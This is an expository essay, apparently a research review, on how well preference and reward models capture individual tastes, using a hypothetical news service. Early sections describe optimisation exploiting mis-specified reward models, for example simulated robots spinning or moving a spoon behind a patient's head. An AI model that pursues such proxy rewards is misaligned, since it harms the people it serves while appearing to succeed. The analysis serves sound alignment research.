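A model that predicts a reader's choices well can still choose badly for that reader. Suppose a service uses a preference model to choose articles, and the model puts a reader's weight for depth on length instead. The test can't detect this error because every in-depth article in the archive is also long. The service then uses a language model to write several versions of a story and picks one with the preference model. The first version is short and scores 0.9 for depth and 0.4 for length. The second repeats itself and scores 0.2 for depth and 1.0 for length. With a weight of 3, the preference model assigns the versions values of 1.2 and 3.0, so the service picks the second, although the first is worth 2.7 to the reader and the second is worth 0.6.

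An error too rare to affect the test can become more likely to matter as a system searches more versions for a high predicted score. Suppose that 1% of all versions are padded in this way, and that the model always ranks a padded version above the others. A test with 15 pairs contains 30 articles, so about three times in four it will include no padded article. If the service uses the model to pick the best of two versions, it will choose a padded one about 2% of the time. If it picks the best of 100, it will choose a padded one about 63% of the time.

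*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with simulated robots. The researchers used the true formula for success in each task to generate the preferences, so the quality of the reference answers was not in question. They trained a model on 52,326 comparisons between examples of robot behaviour, then trained a new robot to maximise that model's score.

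| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned preferences | Success after training on the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot failed because nearly all the examples showed a spoon approaching the patient's mouth from the front. In those examples, a robot did better the further back it moved the spoon, so the model learned to reward backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The new robot then tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, and the new robot folded its arm and spun.

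The failing robots had done what the learned model rewarded. It gave them higher scores than the successful robots, so poor training doesn't explain their failures. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help. In one case, models that correctly predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data that predicted 98.5%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the general problem as a change in the kind of response the reward model has to judge. Researchers measure its accuracy on one collection of responses, but training moves the system toward responses that are rare in or missing from that collection. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited data from the original collection may not lead to the best system. It proposes refitting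 the reward model during training, with more weight on the examples most relevant to the system's current responses. This improved results on two language tasks without new human judgments.

### How well does accuracy predict the result?

In 2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reported only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of chatbots trained with it. Later studies suggest that the strength of the relationship depends on whether developers use the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several chatbot responses or to train the chatbot.

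Malik and colleagues tested reward models both for choosing among responses and for training chatbots. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their accuracy on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and coding. In training with 17 reward models, very low accuracy went with poor results, but models with scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 trained almost equally good chatbots. Some of the most accurate reward models hardly helped, because their developers had built them from a different language model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

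The relationship was even weaker in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026). They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Part of the reason is that some errors do no harm, such as when a reward model misjudges a response that the chatbot almost never writes. Shang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that an error can help. In one simulation, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the system starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. If the reward model scores every response correctly, the system settles on the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly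 gives the mediocre response −1, the system moves straight to the best one.

For personal preferences, the evidence is thinner. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the results they produced. Accuracy on two earlier tests of personal preference correlated with the results at only 0.03 to 0.14. Accuracy on their own test, which they call a faithful predictor, correlated at 0.26 for picking the best of 16 responses and 0.37 for training. But a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The thousands of questions in the test make each model's score precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models.

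*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested how well reward models choose from increasing numbers of personalised texts, measuring quality by overlap in wording with a reference text. On a dataset of scholarly writing, the texts that two general-purpose reward models chose from 64 candidates scored lower than a single candidate taken without any selection. A ranking model adapted to the individual chose better texts as the number of candidates grew, and its choices from 64 scored highest on all nine datasets. The differences were small, but they suggest that failing to account for the individual can do more harm when a pooled model has more candidates to choose from.

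The news service runs little risk if it uses the model only to choose between two archive articles similar to those in its test. The risk is higher if the model picks one article from thousands, and highest if the service trains a language model to write whatever scores highest. In those two cases, the service should ask readers to judge the articles that the model picks alongside those picked by a pooled model. If it trains a language model, it should repeat the check after each round of training, because the new articles may no longer resemble any that readers have judged.

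## Is a user's approval of the model evidence that it is accurate?

The news service could also show readers output from its model of them and ask whether that output is right. This endorsement test might use a profile ("You love long investigations and aren't into sport"), a prediction about two articles, or a recommendation. Readers either judge one of these on its own or say which of two is better.

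An endorsement test can reveal errors that test articles do not. For example, if a model mistakes a reader's preference for depth for a preference for length, the reader can object when their profile says "You love long articles."

However, people also approve of descriptions that contain little information about them. Psychologists call this the personal validation, Barnum or Forer effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces research on it back to 1949 and notes that people like a description better when they think someone wrote it for them, even if the wording is the same. It also reports that people find invented AI predictions more valid and more personal when the predictions are positive. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants generally found fictitious predictions about their own behaviour convincing, whether the supposed source was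 AI, astrology or a personality test.

Most readers would probably accept "You value serious journalism but enjoy something lighter in the evening" as a description of themselves. A 90% approval rate for such profiles is little evidence that they are accurate unless readers would reject a profile made for someone else. Asking people to choose between two profiles of themselves is a better test, because neither profile gains an advantage from vagueness if both are equally vague.

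### Two models of the same person

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in their experiments on moral dilemmas and films. Everyone made 20 choices, and two of the three interfaces showed three inferences after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". People could affirm or remove each inference in one of these interfaces, and change its level on a five-step scale in the other. For films, the scale ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

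The researchers then fitted two models to each person's answers. For people who only made choices, one model used relevant qualities and the other used random combinations of the data. For everyone else, both models used the relevant qualities, but only one also used the person's corrections.

People who had given corrections saw a summary from each model, without being told which was which, and said on a six-point scale which was more accurate. All three groups also rated one prediction from each model on a six-point scale. Where possible, the researchers chose pairs of options on which the two models disagreed.

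Positive numbers in the table favour the model with relevant qualities in the choices-only rows and the model with corrections in the other rows. Each row covers 146 to 153 people.

| Domain and interface | Accuracy, best settings | Accuracy, settings people judged | Preference between summaries | Difference in prediction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | +8.1 points | +7.3 points | Not analysed | +1.46 |
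| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | +6.8 | +4.6 | Not analysed | +2.17 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

For films with affirm-or-remove feedback, accuracy was 0.7 points lower with the corrections than without them (p = 0.84), or about 21 fewer correct predictions out of 3,020. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval for the change from about −2.1 to +0.7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely. Yet people preferred the summary that used their corrections and rated its model's predictions higher.

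The two accuracy columns differ because they use different settings. The second column uses the settings of the models people judged, which the software fitted during the session. Those settings were fixed in advance and gave corrections more weight than was usually best for prediction. For the first column, the researchers later chose better settings by testing them on other participants. The second column is the fairer comparison with approval, and it makes the film result more general. At the settings people judged, three of the four groups that gave corrections preferred the corrected model without a significant gain in accuracy. The fourth, which used affirm-or-remove feedback on dilemmas, had the largest gain in accuracy and the lowest approval on both measures. Four groups are too few to show that approval and accuracy move in opposite directions, but there is no sign here that they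 rise together.

Approval did track accuracy when the difference between the models was large. People who only made choices rated the predictions of the model with relevant qualities much higher, and that model was also several points more accurate. These people had made no corrections, so they weren't approving of a model because it had used their corrections.

### Why approval could rise without accuracy

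Vagueness can't easily explain the film result, because both summaries listed the same ten qualities, divided into the person's five highest and five lowest. Flattery is a more plausible explanation, because people could remove inferences they disliked. Someone told "You downplay moral integrity" has a reason to object whether or not it is true. But the preference for corrected summaries was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, even though few people are ashamed of their taste in action films. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest instead that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words.

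People may also have recognised their own corrections in the summary. Someone who has just said several times that they love science fiction will look for it there. In both domains, the preference was stronger among people who could change the level of an inference than among those who could only affirm or remove it. This is consistent with people feeling that the summary was partly their own work, but choosing a level also gives the model more information.

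Authorship is a weaker explanation for the prediction ratings, since a predicted choice between two new films doesn't display the corrections. The researchers favoured pairs on which at least one model was confident, which may help explain those ratings. Suppose the models disagree on 10 pairs out of 100. The corrected model is right about the two on which a model is most confident, but only three of the other eight. Each model is right on five of the ten, so they are equally accurate, but a person who sees only those two pairs will prefer the corrected model.

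The corrections may also have contained real information that the 20 choices could hardly reveal. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people with known preferences who gave correct feedback about 90% of the time. At the settings used in the film experiment, this feedback raised accuracy by only 1.2 points with either interface. The real gains of 0.1 and 0.5 points are not much smaller, so the film result is weak evidence that people's corrections were wrong. On dilemmas, the simulated gains were 3.7 and 5.7 points, and the real gains were 1.8 and 1.1. People's corrections on dilemmas therefore seem to have been less informative than the simulated ones. The researchers suggest this may be because people systematically overstate or understate some qualities.

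The choices and the corrections may also have described different things. The film question asked what people would rather watch "right now", while a correction such as "I love historical films" describes a general taste. Someone in the mood for a comedy could make choices that the corrected model predicts badly and still be right to prefer its summary. All 20 choices came from one session, so they can't show which model would predict choices better over the next month.

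### Choosing between recommendations

An endorsement test can avoid describing the person. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were health professionals deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed. Participants compared policies by their simulated outcomes, including the life-years saved and the survival rates of six age groups. They answered ten random questions and ten from an adaptive method, which chose each question based on their earlier answers. About half of the participants answered the random questions first.

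An algorithm used each set of ten answers to recommend one of 25 policies. It chose the policy with the highest worst-case utility, which is the policy's utility under the least favourable weights consistent with the person's answers. In the final question, the person chose which of the two recommended policies they preferred.

After quality checks, 193 people remained. About 20% were indifferent, some of them because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 the policy from the random ones. The paper calls this a 21% advantage, which is the gap in percentage points among people with a preference. Of all 193 people, 49% preferred the adaptive method's policy.

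This is direct evidence that the adaptive questions led to recommendations people liked better, and flattery is an unlikely explanation because nobody was judging a description of themselves. But the participants' judgment is another stated choice, in the same form as the earlier questions, so it can be inconsistent in the same ways. The whole questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 displayed outcomes. About half of the participants didn't work in healthcare.

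The test also can't show that either policy was the person's favourite, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the adaptive method had learned more about individuals either, since that method may have recommended policies that most people like. Offering a third policy, recommended from another participant's answers, would have helped check this.

### When people see the accuracy score first

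In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. Fifteen people, including staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, each completed two models of their own views. One was trained on their choices between pairs of possible recipients. The other was a scoring rule they wrote themselves, which gave points for factors such as travel time and poverty.

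The researchers called the models X and Y so that people wouldn't favour one method. They showed each person graphs of both models and how often each had matched the person's answers to 50 new comparisons. They also went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Ten people then said the learned model represented their thinking better, and five chose their own rule.

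Accuracy figures are available for 14 of the 15 people. On average, the learned models matched 83% of their answers and the written rules matched 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and less accurate for three, with one tie. The totals are consistent with only one person having chosen the less accurate model. But people saw the accuracy figures before they decided, so their approval is not independent evidence that those figures measured the right thing. Many had also retrained the learned model after writing their rule, so it reflected their more recent thinking.

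The clearest exception was an employee of a recipient organisation, who chose his own rule over the learned model, although the rule matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions, and he didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons. If he was right, the 90% measured how well the model copied judgments he no longer agreed with.

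A member of the charity's staff had the opposite reaction. Her rule prioritized income and poverty, while the comparisons made her think about daily problems such as travel time. She found the rule appealing but chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. For both people, approving a model partly meant deciding which of their own answers to trust. That decision is useful information, but people can make it badly, as participants did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

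### Satisfaction with the result

A satisfaction rating covers much more than the model's accuracy. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* had people steer a text summary or the colours of a photograph toward their taste, with 30 people for each combination of interface and task. After four rounds, people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20. The researchers combined four ratings into one satisfaction score: whether the result met expectations, whether the person was satisfied with it, whether the AI had improved it in response to feedback, and whether the person could have done better alone.

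The score is hard to interpret because someone who knows little about editing photographs may doubt that they could do better, even if the colours don't suit them. A person may also credit the AI with responding to feedback because the picture kept changing.

The paper reports that its recommended interface, which combines ranking with rating, led to higher utility than the other five interfaces, but not to significantly higher satisfaction than the others that show several options at once. This looks like the reverse of the film result, but the evidence is weak. Part of the utility measure is the system's own estimate from people's rankings, and no one checked that estimate against new choices. For text summaries, the paper's table shows no significant advantage on that estimate over the two other ranking interfaces (p = 0.78 and 0.39), although the body of the paper reports one.

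The satisfaction comparisons were also imprecise. Standard errors were almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, so the study could easily have missed differences smaller than about 8 points. The text and tables also conflict in places. For text summaries, satisfaction was not significantly higher with paired choices than with single ratings according to the results section, but the table gives p < 0.001.

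### A test that could separate the explanations

To test why readers approve of a corrected profile, the news service could wait a month, until they have probably forgotten most of their corrections. It would then show each reader three unlabelled profiles: one learned from their choices, one learned from their choices and corrections, and an equally flattering one of someone else. Readers would also choose between new articles for which the models behind the first two profiles predict different choices.

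| Main reason for approval | Someone else's flattering profile | Preference for the corrected profile after a month | New choices on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery or vagueness | Almost as popular as their own | Lasts if the profile is still the more flattering | Corrected model does no better |
| Recognising their own corrections | Less popular than their own | Fades | Corrected model does no better |
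| Real information | Less popular than their own | Lasts | Corrected model is right more often |

Using only disputed pairs makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of all pairs and the corrected model is right on 56% of those. Its overall accuracy is only 1.2 points higher, the same as the gain in the film simulation. About 540 choices on disputed pairs, or roughly four from each of 151 people, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The service would need about 5,400 choices on randomly selected pairs to include 540 disputed ones.

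Readers should make the new choices over several days, so that their mood on one evening doesn't determine the result. They should also choose before they see either model's prediction, because people sometimes defend choices they never made.

### Approval as a goal in itself

There are reasons to care about approval even if it is poor evidence of accuracy. A reader who can inspect and correct a profile has some control over how the service treats them. Participants in the food donation study said that being able to help design the algorithm made it seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Some people also found grounds for criticism when they saw the models. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, though she still thought the collective algorithm was fair.

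Participants may approve of a system that other people affected by it would reject. Lee and colleagues didn't recruit the people who ate the donated food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and relied on employees of the recipient organisations to represent their interests. The people who ate the food might have found the final algorithm unfair even if everyone who built it was satisfied.

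People can also approve of an algorithm's advice because they trust algorithms too much. Johnston and colleagues mention this risk and suggest treating a recommended policy as a starting point for refinement. A reader's objection can determine what the news service's model should do without showing that its prediction was wrong. If a reader deletes "You love celebrity gossip" from their profile, the service could stop recommending gossip even if its records show that the reader opens every gossip story.

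## What could replace or supplement stated preferences as the reference?

A reader's approval of a profile is another stated judgment, so it can't independently check the others. For a different kind of reference, the news service could give readers a set of preferences to act on, or have language models play readers whose tastes it already knows. It could also keep asking real readers, but only after they have had time and information.

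### Assigned preferences

Researchers can know the right answers in advance if they assign people a goal. The economist Vernon Smith made this a standard method in market experiments. A buyer might learn that a token is worth $8 to them, buy one for $5 and keep the $3 difference. When he set out the idea as induced value theory in 1976, Smith argued that the payment must depend on people's choices and be large enough to outweigh other motives, such as boredom.

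In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used assigned goals to study how people turn a goal into choices. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Unlike Smith's buyers, participants earned a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to choose by the score.

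Even someone who knows the scoring rules exactly can compare two paths in more than one way. Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Two paths each take three moves. The first collects two coins and ends six moves from the destination, while the second collects none and ends two moves away. The first has the higher score so far (−1 against −3), but the second has the higher best possible final score (45 against 43). An algorithm that assumes people compare scores so far will misinterpret the choices of someone who compares possible final scores.

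Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices match one rule or the other. They displayed the relevant figures beside each path, taught people the rule, or only reworded the question. They changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the first rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the second. The table shows how often choices matched each rule with and without the intervention.

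| Intervention | People per group | Match with score so far | Match with best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The effect of displaying the figures is the best supported, because the other groups were tiny. The significance tests treated several hundred choices from nine or ten people as independent, which makes the smaller effects look more certain than they are. Many people were also excluded, sometimes unevenly across groups. In the teaching experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the comparison group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the second rule. In a version of the game where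 tunnels moved the vehicle at random, rewording the question made no significant difference to how often choices matched the intended rule.

The researchers knew the true scores, so they could also check whether an algorithm recovered them. People who had learned the score-so-far rule followed it much more often than the comparison group, yet an algorithm that assumed this rule often failed to recover scores that led to good driving. Most of the pairs compared two paths of three moves. Adding 10 points to the value of every move adds 30 to both paths, which leaves every such comparison unchanged. But a driver maximizing those inflated scores would keep driving and never deliver anything. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early. Measuring agreement on more three-move pairs could not have exposed the problem,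 because the wrong scores predict those pairs just as well.

The news service could run a similar test by telling readers to value depth at 3 points and local relevance at 1, and paying them according to the articles the model later picks. It could then check whether each interface recovered those weights. But a reader in the chat could type "depth matters three times as much", which few people could say about their own tastes. A fairer version would let readers learn the weights from practice rounds that show only the points each article earned.

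The test works better for ruling an interface out than for approving it. An interface that can't recover clear, fixed weights from people trying to convey them is unlikely to recover vaguer ones. But success doesn't show that readers' own preferences take the form of a weighted sum, because the service chose that form for the test.

### Simulated users

A language model can also play a person whose tastes the researcher has written down. The elicitation method tries to recover this written profile without seeing it. A simulated user can answer thousands of questions at little cost.

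*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of choosing questions on 200 simulated film viewers. OpenAI's o3 turned each real person's MovieLens ratings into a paragraph about their tastes, and a second language model used the paragraph to play the viewer. The questioner, which couldn't see the paragraph, asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films after each answer. The simulated viewer then scored every film from 1 to 5.

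Like OPEN, BED-LLM picks the question with the highest expected information gain, but it represents possible users as written profiles instead of sets of weights. Using information gain matters because an unpredictable answer can still be useless. Few people could guess a stranger's favourite ice cream, but knowing it wouldn't help predict which films the stranger likes. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a model told to ask informative questions and those of a version that looked only for unpredictable answers.

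The result could depend on the questioner and the viewer being the same model. To choose a question, BED-LLM generates several profiles and uses its language model to predict how a person with each profile would answer. Suppose the model predicts that anyone who likes war films also likes long films. If the same model plays the viewer, its answers will probably fit that prediction, and the questioner will seem better at inferring preferences than it would with a real fan of war films. Choudhury and colleagues also tested pairs of different models, and BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the two came from different families. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on using the same model twice. However, two language models trained on similar text may share associations that don't hold for real viewers.

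Another problem remains even with different models, because the simulated viewer both answers the questions and grades the films. If it misreads its own profile, it can make the same mistake in both places, much as a real reader can overstate a taste for serious journalism twice. Choudhury and colleagues started from real ratings, so they could have checked for this by keeping some of each person's ratings out of the profile and testing whether BED-LLM's final picture of the viewer predicted them.

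In *TO-GATE*, one language model sees the task and the user's profile and writes the ideal answer, another plays the user, and GPT-4 judges the final responses, so the comparison involves no human judgment.

A simulation can also compare the reconstructed profile directly with the hidden one. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask up to ten questions about films and measured how many words its record of the conversation shared with the hidden profile. Training raised two measures of overlap, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match.

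Shared words are a crude measure of shared meaning. "The user likes silly comedies" and "The user dislikes silly comedies" share four of their five words, while "Enjoys daft slapstick" shares none with either. Questions also score better when they cover topics the profile happens to mention. When the questioner asks about something else, the simulated user has no answer, even if the person behind the profile had strong views on it.

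The results also depended on the simulated user. The same questioner scored higher with a simulated user that Montazeralghaem and colleagues had trained for the task than with a Gemini model they had not trained, which more often failed to find answers in the profile. They had trained both the questioner and their simulated user on material from the same process, so part of the gain may come from how well the two were matched.

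### Do simulated users behave like people?

The most direct way to test simulated users against real people is to run the same experiment on both. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but it agreed with individuals' judgments far less than those individuals agreed with themselves. The simulated users also resembled one another more than real people did, and the position of a response on the screen influenced them more.

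A simulation that gets the overall ranking right may be good enough for choosing between chatbots, since a better chatbot tends to please most people. Comparing elicitation interfaces is harder because they differ in how much they reveal about each individual, and the simulation was weakest at the individual level.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested systems that learn a person's writing style from their edits. When GPT-4o did the editing, two learning methods needed only one edited summary to beat a system that learned nothing, and then stopped improving. When 30 people did the editing, only one of the two methods improved over ten summaries, and the eight people who used it seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) after GPT-4o edited them and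 88 after people did.

The results disagree less than they seem to. The main test in the simulation compared the methods with one another, while the test with people compared each method's first and last summaries. The analysis also included only 30 of the 76 people recruited, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The difference in length is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the simulated editors' preferences differed from people's.

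*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated preferences with those of whole audiences instead of individuals. It used 29 real design tests in which 2,073 people had chosen among versions of apps, websites and illustrations. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite as the real audience in 53% of 78 tasks, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 65%, though the improvement could be due to chance. Even a perfect simulation would score below 100%, because each test had only about 70 people and a new sample would sometimes prefer a different design. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which sells tests with real people and so has an interest in the result.

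Other comparisons suggest how simulated users go wrong:

- They are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in a standard test of AI agents. The simulators cooperated more and complained less, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people.
- They vary too little. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated versions of particular people gave answers that correlated with those people's own at 0.46 on one questionnaire. But on one question, 99.8% of the simulated people gave the recommended answer, compared with 71.5% of the real ones.
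- Like pooled models, they can be accurate on average without capturing anyone in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of personality scores stayed close to the population average.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Newer models may narrow the gap, but a service would have to check whether they do for its own readers and questions.

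These faults could bias a comparison of interfaces. A simulated reader answers the fortieth question as patiently as the first and never gives vague replies out of distraction or hurry, so a long interview will tend to look better than it would with people. A written profile also gives the chat the same advantage that assigned weights do, because the simulated reader can repeat the profile almost word for word. Simulated readers are still useful for checking whether an interface repeats itself or misses obvious tastes before it is tested with real readers.

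### Considered judgments

Considered judgments are the answers people give after they have had time, information or a chance to discuss the question. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nobody meets that standard, but a study can bring people closer to it. For example, the news service could have readers finish both articles before choosing between them. The political scientist James Fishkin devised a more extensive process called deliberative polling. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again.

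The case for using considered judgments as the reference is strongest when a decision affects other people and a quick answer is likely to overlook something. A participant who compares two transplant policies in half a minute may miss that one does badly for disadvantaged patients. Their answer after an hour with the figures is a better basis for policy, even if it is harder to predict from what they said at the start.

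The case for using considered judgments as the reference is weaker for everyday recommendations. A reader may conclude on reflection that they should read more about pensions, but that is little help in choosing an article for the train home. Considered judgments are also slow to collect. If reading two articles takes 20 minutes, a test with 15 pairs takes five hours.

The main danger is that the process steers people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the participants who had learned the score-so-far rule how often they agreed with it. The average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), yet about three-quarters of their choices followed the rule. They also rated the explanations 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness. People can therefore answer as they were taught, and find the teaching helpful, without being convinced. The researchers had told these participants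 which path was better, which a fair deliberation would never do. But a briefing that leaves out some considerations might have a milder effect of the same kind, and would favour any model built around the considerations it covers.

A researcher can look for steering by using more than one fair process. Suppose the service asks readers whether it should name people on trial, and half say no at first. One group then discusses the question starting with privacy, another starts with the public's right to know, and a third group just waits a week.

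| | Privacy first | Right to know first | Waiting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both discussions lead readers to a similar view | 64% say no | 62% say no | 51% say no |
| The starting point steers readers | 64% say no | 39% say no | 51% say no |

In the first row, something the two discussions had in common changed readers' minds, and the service has some reason to prefer the later answers. In the second row, the answers depend on who wrote the agenda. Both discussions could leave out the same argument, so the two groups could agree even if the discussions were unfair. The service should have someone with no stake in either interface write the materials, and give the same materials to both groups of readers.

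### A study that combines the remedies

None of these alternatives can replace readers' own answers, but the service can collect answers in a way that exposes the main weaknesses of those answers. Suppose it recruits 600 readers and randomly assigns 300 to five minutes of paired choices and 300 to five minutes of chat.

The next day, every reader judges 40 new pairs of articles. Twenty are typical of the front page, and 20 are trade-offs in which one article is deeper and the other more local. For a random half of each kind, the reader chooses between the two articles. For the rest, the reader rates each article separately, and the service infers their preference from the ratings. Two weeks later, readers judge ten of the pairs again in the same format. They then make one binding choice between two articles and spend ten minutes reading the one they picked. A pooled model, fitted to other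 readers, also predicts all of these answers.

The table gives the main patterns the service might find. "Leads" means that the models built from one interface's records are right more often.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The chat leads in both formats, on trade-offs, after two weeks and on the binding choice | The chat tells the model more about what readers want, and the service should adopt it |
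| Paired choices lead when readers choose, and the chat leads when they rate | Neither is better in general; paired choices suit a page of headlines, where readers choose |
| The chat leads on typical pairs but not on trade-offs | The chat helps with easy decisions, but there is no sign that it reveals how readers weigh depth against local relevance |
| Both interfaces score about the same as the pooled model | Five minutes of questions add little to what the service could guess from other readers |
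| The chat leads the next day but not after two weeks | The chat changed readers' answers for a while, or picked up a passing mood |
| The chat trails, its readers repeat fewer of their answers, and the pooled model also does worse on them | The chat's readers gave noisier answers, and its models may be just as accurate |
| The chat leads on hypothetical choices but trails on the binding one | The chat predicts what readers say they would read, and paired choices predict what they read when it costs them time |
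| No clear difference on any test | Any difference is too small for this study to find, and the service can pick the interface that readers find easier |

Besides serving as a baseline, the pooled model acts as a control, because it never sees either record. If it scores differently in the two groups, the cause must be the readers or their answers. Suppose the pooled model is right about 75% of readers' settled preferences, and readers flip on 10% of answers after paired choices but 15% after the chat. It will then score 70% in the first group and 67.5% in the second, by the earlier noise formula. Some of the lower score of the chat's models could therefore be due to noisier answers.

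Some of the tests can detect much smaller differences than others. If the models are right about 70% of the time on average, and their accuracy varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3 points on the 20 next-day choices. On the single binding choice, the difference would have to be about 10 points for the same chance of detection. A small lead on the hypothetical choices and a small deficit on the binding one could therefore appear even if the true ranking is the same on both.

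The service should also decide in advance which result will determine its choice of interface. Two formats and two kinds of pair, each tested twice, give eight comparisons, and the binding choice adds a ninth. If the interfaces were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one looking significant at the 5% level. For a front page, the sensible main measure is accuracy on next-day choices, with typical pairs and trade-offs weighted by how often the service faces each.

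Even the first pattern in the table could arise because the chat permanently changed readers' tastes. The service could check this by moving a random half of each reader's next-day pairs to the day before they use the interface and scoring the model on both halves. If the chat's models do clearly better on the later half and the paired-choice models don't, the chat has probably moved readers toward its models' predictions.
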